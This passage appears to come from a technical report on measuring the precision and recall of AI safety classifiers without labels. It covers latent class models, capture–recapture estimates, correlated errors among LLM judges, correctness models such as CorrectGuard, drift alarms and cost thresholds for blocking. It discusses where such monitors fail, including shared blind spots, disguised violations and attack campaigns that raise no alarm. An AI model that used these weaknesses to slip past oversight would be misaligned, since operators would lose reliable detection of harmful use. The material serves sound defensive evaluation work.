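In 1980, Hui and Walter described a way to estimate error rates with only two medical tests. If both tests are used in two populations with different prevalence but the same error rates, the results give six independent numbers, which matches the six unknowns (the prevalence in each population and the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test). An operator might try this by running two classifiers on traffic from two of its products. Each classifier's false-positive rate would have to be the same on both products, which is unlikely if one has many more biology students, whose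 harmless questions may be flagged more often.

The standard method for fitting such a model comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), and *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) applies it to classifiers. The method starts with a guess at the probability that each item is a violation, such as the share of detectors that flagged it. It uses those probabilities to estimate the prevalence of violations and each detector's error rates, uses those estimates to update the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

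The equations always have a second solution in which violations and harmless items swap places. To rule it out, the operator assumes that the detectors flag violations more often than harmless items. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that this assumption is weaker than the one majority voting requires. One small model in its tests accepted about 88% of correct answers and 79% of wrong ones. A majority vote over repeated ratings from that model would accept most wrong answers, while a latent class model can still use the difference between the two rates. With a difference that small, though, the correct labels are hard to recover. The analysis also has to allow for correlation between ratings, because five ratings of the same item by one model aren't independent.

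Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose three detectors in the running example each have a recall of 80% and 5,000 false flags a day. Their errors are independent except that all three flag the same 500 harmless exchanges, such as novelists' requests for poisoning scenes. Independent detectors would almost never all make the same false flag, so the model counts the 500 as violations. It estimates about 1,450 violations a day instead of 1,000 and, for each detector, a recall of 89% instead of 80% and a precision of 22% instead of 14%. The hidden class in the model is the set of exchanges these detectors tend to flag together, which can differ from the set of policy violations.

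Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common causes of correlated errors: tests may measure the same biomarker, and severe cases may be easier for every test to detect. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates and made their intervals miss the true values too often. The estimates were still much better than those obtained by treating one imperfect test as the truth.

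Models can include terms for dependence between detectors' errors. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one family of such models. These terms require more than three detectors, because three leave no spare equations. A fourth detector gives 15 equations for nine unknowns, so the model can include some dependence terms. The operator still has to decide which detectors might share errors, and in what way.

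*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' votes, including correlated errors, so it doesn't have to assume that the judges err independently. For example, if two detectors disagree on 10,000 exchanges, they have made at least 10,000 errors between them, whatever the correct labels are. This can prove that at least one detector falls short of a target, but not that either one meets it, since two detectors that agree everywhere may both be wrong.

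### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation can estimate how many violations two detectors missed, and reviewers have to label only the flagged exchanges. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes an equivalent method for two inspectors who each overlook some defects.

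Suppose detector A, the classifier in the running example, flags 800 violations. Detector B flags 500, and 400 of those are also among A's. A has therefore caught 400 of B's 500, or 80%. If A does equally well on the violations that B missed, its 800 are 80% of the total:

total violations = (A's violations × B's violations) / violations flagged by both = 800 × 500 / 400 = 1,000

The two detectors together found 900 violations and missed an estimated 100. If B also makes about 5,000 false flags, reviewers would need around 90 hours to read every exchange that either detector flagged. Random review of unflagged traffic took 1,250 hours and produced a much rougher estimate of recall.

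The labels have to be accurate, because false flags outnumber true ones. If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of false flags as violations, each detector gains about 100 violations that the other didn't flag. The counts become 900 for A, 600 for B and 400 for both, the estimated total rises to 1,350, and A's estimated recall falls to 67%. Reviewing everything marked as a violation a second time would remove most of this error.

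Independence between the detectors matters more, and reviewing the flags cannot establish it. If A and B have the same blind spots, they also tend to catch the same violations. Suppose A catches 480 of B's 500 violations instead of 400. The estimated total is then 833, and A appears to catch 96% of violations when it really catches 80%. The 95% confidence interval for A's recall runs from about 94% to 97%, which excludes the true value because the interval covers only sampling error. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) reports that wrong assumptions of this kind significantly affected every estimator it examined, including its own.

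Detectors can be dependent even if they have nothing in common, because some violations are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 violations are blunt requests, of which A catches all and B catches 80%. The other half are disguised, and A catches 60% of them and B 20%. Within each kind, the two detectors miss violations independently. A still finds 800 in total and B finds 500, but both catch 460, so A's apparent recall is 460/500, or 92%, while its true recall is 80%.

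Here the operator can correct the estimate by calculating separately for each kind of request. This gives 500 × 400 / 400 = 500 for blunt requests and 300 × 100 / 60 = 500 for disguised ones. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture–recapture to deaths in Gaza, reviews more general ways to adjust for known characteristics. They all require a record of the characteristic that makes a case hard to find. An operator can record an exchange's language or topic, but it may not know which disguises make both detectors fail.

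Shared blind spots and differences in difficulty both make the estimated total too low and the estimated recall too high. A capture–recapture estimate is therefore best treated as an upper limit on recall. If it gives 60%, the classifier probably has a serious problem, but 96% is weak evidence that it doesn't. The bias can reverse if the developers built B specifically to catch what A misses, because the overlap would then be unusually small.

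### How much detectors' errors overlap

Two detectors trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. If the data contain no Zulu, both may miss harmful requests in Zulu. If annotators labeled rude messages as hateful, both will learn to flag profanity. Developers also use language models to generate and label training examples, so two detectors from different companies may have learned the same model's errors.

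*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. This was more common among models that shared characteristics and among more accurate models. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

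Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of judges. Nine model judges from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so dividing the number of judges by the design effect, as for clustered flags, shows that the panel was worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% predicted by independence. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers. Differences in difficulty between items, measured by how much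 people disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had model judges choose the better of two responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safe responses, ten judgments from five open-weight models with two prompts each provided about as much evidence as three independent judges. Three frontier judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had an error correlation of 0.60 and provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their average accuracy was 71%, and their majority vote was 68% accurate. On a general benchmark where these three judges were over 90% accurate, they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

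These correlations can be put into the capture–recapture example. They come from choices between two responses and mix different kinds of error, so they may not match the correlation between two guards' misses on rare violations. They do give an idea of what is plausible:

| Correlation between misses | Violations flagged by both | Estimated total | A's apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1,000 | 80% |
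| 0.07 | 414 | 966 | 83% |
| 0.16 | 432 | 926 | 86% |
| 0.40 | 480 | 833 | 96% |

On the general benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, slightly higher than in the bottom row. Choosing a second detector from another provider is therefore not enough to make it independent of the first. Pairs of one frontier and one open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07 on the same benchmark, and the averages reported for the safety data imply about 0.16. A second detector of a very different kind may give a better estimate of recall than a second state-of-the-art guard, even if it is less accurate.

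The operator can partly check whether the detectors miss the same violations by testing both on violations found by other means, such as user reports or red-teaming, as long as neither detector's flags influenced which ones were recorded. If A misses 20% of these violations and B misses 50%, independent detectors would jointly miss about 10%. In the example with an overlap of 480, they jointly miss 18%. With 200 known violations, that is about 20 joint misses versus about 36, a large enough difference to notice. A low count rules out strong dependence only for the kinds of violation in the set.

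## Models that predict when the classifier is wrong

Instead of inferring errors from scores or agreement, an operator can train a second model to predict them. A correctness model takes an item and the classifier's decision on it, and outputs the probability that the decision is right. Building one takes three steps:

1. Gather labeled items, usually from public benchmarks or the operator's own tests.
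2. Run the classifier on them and record whether each decision matches the label.
3. Train a model to predict that record from the item and the decision.

The correctness model can then score live decisions without any labels, and the scores give an error rate:

estimated error rate = average of (1 − probability that the decision is right)

Averaging the predicted error probabilities over flagged traffic estimates one minus precision, and summing them over unflagged traffic estimates the number of misses. As with averaging the classifier's own scores, this works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Sandoval and Topcu prove that average confidence equals true accuracy under calibration, but the calibration must hold on current traffic, and drift can break it. A separate model has an advantage over the classifier's own scores because it may learn where the classifier is confidently wrong.

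The model that predicts a classifier's errors doesn't have to be related to the classifier. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer exam questions correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's correctness about as well, at 78.2%. An operator can therefore build a correctness model for a commercial classifier without access to its internals.

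A correctness model also learns how often the classifier was wrong on the training data, and that rate can be very different on live traffic. On the balanced benchmark in the running example, the classifier flagged 8,005 items, five of them wrongly, and passed 11,995, of which 2,000 were misses. A correctness model that learned only these averages would estimate live precision at 99.9% instead of 14%, and misses at about 1.7 million a day instead of 200. A model that reads each item should do much better, but its probabilities still reflect the benchmark's mix of harmful and harmless items, as the classifier's own scores do.

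### Traffic that nobody may read

Correctness models are most appealing where the operator has promised that no employee will read the traffic. Under Microsoft's terms for models hosted in its Foundry service, approved customers can have abuse monitoring without data storage or human review, though AI models may still review prompts and responses as they pass through. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible business customers that its staff won't see their content even when a safety system flags it, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert.

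Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default data retention period of at least 30 days for the company's most capable models, with a temporary exception for some customers. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic calls retention essential for catching attacks that span several requests, but expects customers to dislike it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* then announced a compromise in which the data can stay in the customer's own cloud account and flags go to the customer's staff. It acknowledges that human review of flags helps clear false positives. Without this review, an operator loses its most direct measurement of precision.

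A correctness model fits these arrangements well because the operator can train it on data that people may read, run it on data that only machines may read, and export only the averages.

Some privacy rules go further and forbid even models from reading the text. An operator who uses embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can't assume that they hide the text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used one OpenAI model's embeddings to reconstruct 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, apart from capitalisation and surrounding spaces. The prompts were only 60 to 80 characters long, so longer texts may be harder to recover.

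Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a fingerprint that discards more information. Their system removes names and other personal details, computes an embedding, and keeps only the sign of each number as a 1 or a 0. It then flips some of the bits at random. The chance that a bit keeps its true value is:

chance of keeping a bit = e^α / (e^α + 1)

Gill and colleagues designed the fingerprints to match rephrased versions of known attacks across services. A smaller α gives more privacy but makes the fingerprints less useful. Raising α from 0.25 to 2 reduces the share of flipped bits from nearly 44% to about 12% and increases the F1 score for matching from 0.65 to 0.94.

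The mathematical guarantee is weak because α limits the privacy loss for only one bit. For a fingerprint of 3,072 bits with α = 2, the worst-case loss is 6,144, which is far too high to guarantee anything. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to reconstruct text from noisy signs. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack that learns to remove added Gaussian noise from embeddings without seeing a clean one. Fingerprints use a different kind of noise, so the attack may not work on them, but it is a reason to test them before calling them unreadable.

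### CorrectGuard

Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tested correctness models for both kinds of restriction. They used up to 6,000 items from each of 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract information, and harmless prompts. In every round they trained on twelve datasets and tested on the one held out. This reasonably imitates moving from benchmarks to unfamiliar traffic, although the held-out datasets are still benchmarks.

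The classifiers were three open guard models, and the correctness models received only decisions from them. One type of correctness model was GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten worked examples. Another was a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task. The cheapest was a small neural network that took as input either an embedding or a BinaryShield fingerprint with α = 2.

The simplest baseline assumes that the guard is always right, so its accuracy equals the guard's own. The table shows how many percentage points the best correctness model of each type gained over that baseline, averaged over the 13 held-out datasets:

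| Guard model | Guard's accuracy | Prompted GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned model | Embedding | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | +25.8 | +14.8 | +14.4 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | +11.2 | +8.2 | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | +13.6 | +6.8 | +1.2 | +3.1 |

A guard chooses between two labels, so predicting that it is wrong is the same as predicting the other label. The large gain for Granite Guardian therefore mostly shows that GPT-5.4 is a better safety classifier than a guard with 2 billion parameters. An operator that can afford to run GPT-5.4 on its traffic might do better to use it as the classifier. The gains were generally smaller for the stronger guards, and they were uneven. For Qwen3Guard, the best prompted version improved on the baseline in only six of the 13 datasets.

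These datasets also contain far more errors than production traffic does. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which was wrong 31% of the time, the best prompted version of the correctness model found 62% of the errors, and 73.5% of the decisions it marked as wrong were wrong. Those averages imply that it also marked roughly 10% of the correct decisions as wrong. In the running example, the classifier makes about 5,200 errors a day. At the same rates, the correctness model would find about 3,200 of them and mark a million correct decisions as wrong. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge, but the share of correct decisions marked as wrong would have to fall by a factor of several hundred before most marks were right.

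Faulkner and colleagues could not measure calibration for GPT-5.4, because its interface exposed only verdicts and not probabilities. Among the other correctness models, the lowest expected calibration error was 0.206, for the fine-tuned Phi-4 model judging GPT-OSS-Safeguard. That is only about a third lower than the 0.307 that results from assuming this guard is always right. The average of a model's predictions can have a smaller error than its calibration error, because overconfidence on some items can cancel underconfidence on others, but the errors are not guaranteed to cancel.

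The ranking was more reliable. Phi-4 separated correct decisions from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.78 for the three guards, where 0.5 is chance. When the team sorted GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions by Phi-4's score, the top fifth were right about 37 percentage points more often than the bottom fifth. Fingerprints ranked decisions less well, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.66.

A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate among accepted decisions (risk) changes with the share of decisions accepted (coverage) when the operator uses such a ranking to accept only the decisions most likely to be right. With the best correctness model for each guard, the operator could accept 23.8–36.1% of decisions at 10% risk, or 37.5–52.0% at 15%. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the best rankings cut risk from 33–44% to 17–22%. With fingerprints, coverage at 10% risk was 14.4% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard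 and under 2% for the other two guards. These curves use the test labels to find each cutoff, so an operator without labels would have to guess which cutoff gives 10% risk on its own traffic.

Faulkner and colleagues conclude that CorrectGuard is useful for ranking decisions and choosing which to accept, but less useful for estimating a guard's overall accuracy. Their results support both claims, though the evidence on fingerprints is limited.

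### Separate predictors for flags and passes

Sandoval and Topcu obtained much better probabilities in an easier setting. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification, reads the classifier's internal state, so it works only for operators who host the classifier themselves. It trains one linear probe on items the classifier passed and another on items it flagged.

The reason for the split is that a pass can be wrong only by missing a violation, and a flag only by stopping something harmless. Suppose a single correctness model gives the same score to 1,000 decisions, of which 950 are passes that are right 99% of the time and 50 are flags that are right 60% of the time. Calibrating the two together gives:

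0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = about 97%

This is 2 points too low for the passes and 37 points too high for the flags. The rarer decision, which in production is the flag, always has the larger error. Across three classifiers, two datasets and ten random splits of each dataset, separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared probe in all 60 cases.

On held-out items from the same datasets, the probes' calibration error was between 0.011 and 0.014, and their AUROC was between 0.936 and 0.961. Reversing every decision that the probes gave a more than 50% chance of being wrong caught between 29% and 81% of the violations that the classifiers had passed. Where it caught 81%, it also raised the share of harmless items blocked from 1.8% to 8.8%, which would be intolerable on most live services.

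All of these results treat the labels from a model judge, GPT-5-Nano, as correct. The judge agreed with the datasets' human labels on 92% to 93% of items. When Sandoval and Topcu rescored the corrections against the human labels, agreement rose in four of the six combinations of classifier and dataset and fell in two. The larger drop, from 98.7% to 95.7%, was for the WildGuard classifier on a dataset that overlapped with its own training data. The probes had learned the judge's interpretation of the policy, including where it differed from the human labels. Except by luck, a correctness model can't match the policy better than its training labels do.

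### From calibration error to production estimates

The lowest calibration error in CorrectGuard is about 15 to 19 times as large as those of Sandoval and Topcu. The difference can't all be attributed to distribution shift, because the studies also differed in other ways. Sandoval and Topcu's probes read the classifier's internal state and were calibrated on data like the test data. Their labels all came from one judge, whereas the 13 datasets in CorrectGuard each had their own labeling rules. The studies also used different classifiers, and those in CorrectGuard were wrong much more often.

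Shift is still probably a large part of the explanation. Xiao and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.03 when a correctness model judged new answers to questions from a familiar dataset. On an unfamiliar dataset, it ranked answers better than a model trained on that dataset did, but it needed recalibration with 5% of the new labels, or about 700, to match that model's calibration. Faulkner and colleagues also found that the ranking held up on new data while the probabilities became inaccurate. An operator that can get 700 labels for its flags doesn't need a correctness model to estimate precision, since reviewing 300 flags already gives a usable estimate.

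The two studies imply very different margins of error for the running example:

| Calibration error on live traffic | Precision (true value 14%) | Misses a day (true value 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 13% to 15% | up to about 110,000 |
| 0.206 | 0% to 35% | up to about 2 million |

The table assumes that the same calibration error applies to flags and to passes, which neither study shows. With an error of 0.011, the precision estimate would be better than one from 300 human reviews, but with an error of 0.206 it would be nearly worthless. The operator can't tell which error applies without labels from its own traffic.

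Neither figure is nearly good enough to estimate recall, as was also the case with the classifier's own scores. Even an error a thousand times smaller than 0.011 would leave the recall estimate anywhere between 72% and 90%.

An operator might check the correctness model on traffic from customers who permit review and then apply it to traffic from those who don't. This is better than using public benchmarks, because both groups use the same product. But it assumes that the model's probabilities are equally well calibrated for both groups, which might not hold because a bank that forbids review may send quite different requests from a small company that allows it.

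### Alarms from predicted errors

A poorly calibrated correctness model may still detect a rise in errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a model to estimate errors and raises an alarm when the share of items with a high estimated error grows. Tracking that share instead of the average allows for less accurate estimates, because they only have to separate likely errors from unlikely ones.

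Sandoval and Topcu built a similar alarm. It counts the decisions whose probability of being right is below 0.5 and those below 0.95, separately for passes and flags. It compares these counts with their usual rates, measured on 2,000 ordinary items, and goes off when the evidence of a sustained increase passes a threshold.

They tested it with ten simulated attack campaigns, each made up of items from a category of harm absent from the probes' training data. Each campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm detected all ten campaigns in all ten repetitions, at a median share of 11.5%. By that point, roughly 420 items from the campaign had gone through.

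On ordinary traffic, the alarm went off in 14 of 90 streams of the same length. The service in the running example handles 19,000 exchanges in under three minutes, so these settings could produce about 80 false alarms a day. Stricter thresholds would reduce that number, but changes in harmless traffic would remain a problem. Suppose 1% of exchanges, or 100,000 a day, normally fall below one of the cutoffs. A campaign that raised the day's violations from 1,000 to 2,000 would increase that count by at most 1%, and a rise in one kind of harmless request could easily do the same.

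A simpler monitor, which compared the distribution of the classifier's own scores with the usual distribution, did nearly as well. It detected all 100 simulated attacks at a median share of 13.4% and gave no false alarms in the 90 ordinary streams. Earlier warnings are therefore a weaker reason to use a correctness model than what the operator can do after an alarm.

After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labeled 300 recent items, retrained the probes, and checked the result on another 300. A repair succeeded if, compared with before the campaign, recall had fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and the share of harmless items blocked had risen by no more than 5 points. If the check failed, they could add labels up to three more times. This worked in 79 of 100 episodes, with a median of 600 labels used per episode. The other 21 used up the label budget, when the method falls back on retraining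 the classifier itself. In a rerun limited only by the supply of data, the same kind of repair worked in 11 of those 21.

Some of the 79 successful episodes hardly count as repairs, since recall improved in only 44 of them. The median improvement across all 79 was 1.4 points. In most of the other 35, the old probes were apparently still good enough to pass. The check had a standard error of 3 to 7 points on recall, so some episodes must have passed or failed by chance. An increase of 5 points in wrongful blocks would be a hundred times the entire false-positive rate in the running example.

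The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in succession, adding each repaired campaign to the normal mix, and two of the five sequences ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. Without an alarm, no labels were collected, so nobody could tell whether those two campaigns were doing harm. The campaigns were also artificial, each adding one category of harm to a fixed collection of English single-turn exchanges, and real drift may be harder to detect.

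### Using the ranking to choose items for review

If people are allowed to read some of the traffic, the operator can use a correctness model to choose which exchanges they read. The operator sorts unflagged exchanges by the predicted chance that the classifier is wrong about them, samples more heavily from the top of the list, and corrects for this with the sampling estimator described earlier. That estimator stays unbiased even if the correctness model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

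How much this helps depends on the AUROC. The table shows what reviewers could expect among the 100,000 unflagged exchanges ranked most likely to be wrong in the running example, about 1% of the total. It assumes that scores for misses and for correct passes follow normal distributions with the same spread:

| AUROC | Example | Misses in the top 1% | Exchanges read per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Separate probes, familiar data | 100 | 1,000 |
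| 0.78 | Phi-4, unseen datasets | 22 | 4,600 |
| 0.66 | Fingerprints, best case | 8 | 12,000 |
| 0.50 | Random order | 2 | 50,000 |

These AUROCs cover all decisions, and the ranking among passes alone may be worse. Even so, a correctness model as good as Phi-4 on unfamiliar data would make the search for misses about eleven times as efficient as random reading. Most misses would still be outside the top 1%, so the operator has to keep sampling the rest.

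As in active testing, the ranking should use information that the classifier's own score lacks. When Sandoval and Topcu gave their probes only the classifier's confidence score instead of its internal state, the share of missed violations that the probes caught fell by 10 to 48 percentage points. The classifier had passed many of those violations with high confidence.

Where only models may read the traffic, the operator can send the lowest-ranked decisions to a stronger model judge, as Faulkner and colleagues suggest. That may find errors worth fixing, but the operator can't correct for the judge's mistakes without human labels from the same traffic. The customer's staff could supply those labels. They already review the flags under Anthropic's arrangement, and a customer could report how many were right without revealing any content. To estimate misses, the customer would also have to review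 a sample of unflagged exchanges.

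## Deciding when the evidence justifies blocking

An operator with a good estimate of precision still has to decide whether it is high enough to justify blocking, which depends on how much harm a correct block prevents and how much trouble a wrong one causes. A precision of 14% may be high enough for a classifier that guards against nerve agents but far too low for one that guards against swearing.

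### The cost rule

Let B be the harm averted by stopping a violation and C the cost of stopping a harmless item, in the same units. If a flagged item has probability p of being a violation, blocking it averts p × B of harm on average and costs (1 − p) × C. Blocking is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

For a whole set of flags, p is the precision. If B is 50 times C, the bar for blocking is 1/51, or about 2%. The 300 reviews in the running example give an interval of 10.5% to 18.4% for precision, which is well above that bar. If B is only five times C, the bar is 1/6, or 16.7%, which lies inside the interval, so the reviews don't settle whether blocking is justified.

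An operator that finds it hard to assign values to B and C can ask how many harmless requests it is willing to block to stop one violation. An answer of 50 means B is 50 times C. In the running example, the classifier blocks about six harmless requests for each violation it stops.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the bar as 1/(1 + B/H), which is C/(B + C) with C renamed H. B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy person is with treatment than without it. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example that scores the harm of each outcome as 95 for an untreated disease, 15 for a treated one, 5 for an unneeded treatment and 0 for leaving a healthy person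 alone. B is then 95 − 15 = 80, H is 5 − 0 = 5, and the bar is 5/85, or 5.9%.

This matters for a safety classifier because a block doesn't always prevent the harm. If half the people whose violations it blocks get the same information elsewhere, B is half the harm of a violation. Halving B from 50C to 25C raises the threshold for blocking from 2% to 3.8%.

The rule is easiest to apply when both mistakes cost money. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) assumes that each error missed by a language model's monitor costs $50 and each false alarm costs $0.42, which gives a threshold of 0.8%. If 2% of queries produce an error, having no monitor costs $1,000 per 1,000 queries, and the best setting in the test reduces this to $8.96. To achieve that, the monitor must catch over 99% of the errors, because missing even 1% would cost $10. A monitor with a recall of 80% would save at most $800.

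*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, separates failures whose harm can be measured in common units, such as a mistaken refund, from those that people can only rank by severity, such as disclosing sensitive personal data. It sets a limit on severe failures instead of trading them off against other harms.

### The least certain items

Precision is an average, so it can clear the bar even when many of the flags don't. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applies the cost rule to each item using that item's own probability. An operator can come close to this by applying it to each score band. These are the bands from the earlier review of 300 flags, 100 from each:

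| Score | Flags a day | Precision (95% interval) | Bar of 2% | Bar of 16.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 3,500 | 3% (1.0% to 8.5%) | unsettled | don't block |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1,700 | 12% (7.0% to 19.8%) | block | unsettled |
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 82% (73.3% to 88.3%) | block | block |

If the minimum precision for blocking is 2%, the case for blocking is marginal for the 60% of flags in the lowest band, even though the overall precision of 14% is well above the minimum. If the minimum is 16.7%, the classifier's overall precision is too low, but blocking the top band is still clearly justified.

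Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a measure called net benefit that puts this on a single scale. Multiplied by the day's traffic, it is:

net benefit = true flags − false flags × C/B

Net benefit is measured in violations stopped. A net benefit of 700 a day is as good as stopping 700 violations a day without blocking anyone else, and a negative net benefit means that blocking is worse than not blocking.

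| Block above | True flags | False flags | Net benefit if B = 50C | Net benefit if B = 5C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 801 | 4,999 | 701 | −199 |
| 0.7 | 696 | 1,604 | 664 | 375 |
| 0.9 | 492 | 108 | 490 | 470 |

So an operator whose classifier fails the cost rule should try a higher threshold before giving up on blocking.

### How much certainty to require

Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected value, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Someone rushing home should take the bus route that has been faster on average, even if the data can't rule out that the other route is just as fast. On this view, an operator with a bar of 16.7% and an estimate of 14% shouldn't block at the current threshold. The interval shows whether collecting more data first is worthwhile.

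Pauker and Kassirer gave doctors the same three choices in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980): withhold treatment, test further, or treat. They derived two threshold probabilities between which testing is worthwhile. In the running example, 1,000 reviews would take only about eight hours of reading. If they found the same 14%, the interval would run from 12.0% to 16.3%, with its upper end just below the bar. With a bar of 2%, waiting isn't worthwhile, because each extra day in shadow mode forgoes a net benefit of about 700 violations stopped.

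The team that built the classifier often also runs the review, and has some freedom to choose the threshold, the period and how to treat unclear cases. The expected-value argument doesn't account for how these choices could bias the estimate, which is a good reason to require a margin of safety before blocking.

An operator that only wants to know whether precision is above the bar can use a one-sided lower bound. This puts the whole 5% risk of error on that side, using 1.645 instead of 1.96 for z in the Wilson formula. For 42 violations in 300 flags, the lower limit is 11.0%. The corresponding upper limit is 17.6%, so the operator still can't show whether precision is above or below 16.7%. Showing that precision is above the 2% bar takes far fewer reviews. Seven violations in 50 flags would give a lower limit of 7.8%.

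The operator should write down the standard for blocking, the policy, the classifier version and the sample size before anyone sees the labels. If it uses the labels to choose a threshold, it should confirm the choice on a fresh sample, because the best score among several thresholds is partly due to luck.

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes criteria of this kind. GitHub scans code for leaked credentials and mainly wanted a language model to reduce false positives among the alerts. A version could advance only if any drop in recall stayed within a range fixed beforehand, however much precision improved. It also had to meet limits on cost, speed and reliability. The chosen system removed 95% of false positives on the offline test set while keeping recall within the range. GitHub considered this enough to justify an online experiment, but not proof of how the system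 would behave in production.

GitHub also found that it couldn't treat dismissed alerts as false positives, because developers dismiss alerts for other reasons, such as having already replaced the credential. The written criteria therefore need to define the labels as well as the numbers.

A constraint on recall is useful only if the operator can check it, so when violations are very rare, the constraint will usually have to apply to stored violations instead of live traffic.

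### Looking at the results as they arrive

Reviewers label flags over days or weeks, but an ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if it is recalculated every evening and labeling stops once it meets the threshold for blocking. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that the guarantee holds only at a sample size fixed before seeing any data. With ten equally spaced looks, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes the true value is about 19%.

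A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each label, that all contain the true value with 95% probability. The operator can look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula, which for yes-or-no labels has this margin:

margin = 0.85 × √[(log log 2n + 0.72 × log(10.4/α)) / n]

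Here n is the number of labels so far, α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and the logarithms are natural. After 300 labels the margin is 11.7 percentage points, three times the 3.9 points of an ordinary interval. It is wider partly because this formula allows for the worst case, a precision of 50%. Howard and colleagues also derive tighter sequences, which are less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals.

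A method based on betting adapts to the data. Suppose the operator wants to show that precision is above 2%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each flag before the reviewer labels it. A violation multiplies the stake by 5.9, and a harmless item multiplies it by 0.9. If precision were exactly 2%, the average multiplier would be:

0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1

If precision were exactly 2%, the bet would be fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. If precision were lower, the bet would be unfavorable and the chance even smaller. So if the stake reaches 20, the operator can stop and conclude with 95% confidence that precision is above 2%.

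Suppose the 6th, 13th and 19th flags are violations. The stake falls to 0.59 after five harmless flags, then rises to 3.5 at the 6th. It falls to 1.9 before rising to 10.9 at the 13th, and falls to 6.5 before reaching 38 at the 19th. Nineteen reviews, or about ten minutes of reading, are enough, which is roughly typical when precision is 14%. Showing that precision is below 16.7% would take about 1,100 reviews even with the best fixed bet, because 14% is so close to that threshold. The operator doesn't have to know in advance which situation it is in.

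*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) turns such bets into a confidence sequence. It runs a separate game against each possible value of the mean and keeps the values for which the stake has not yet reached 20.

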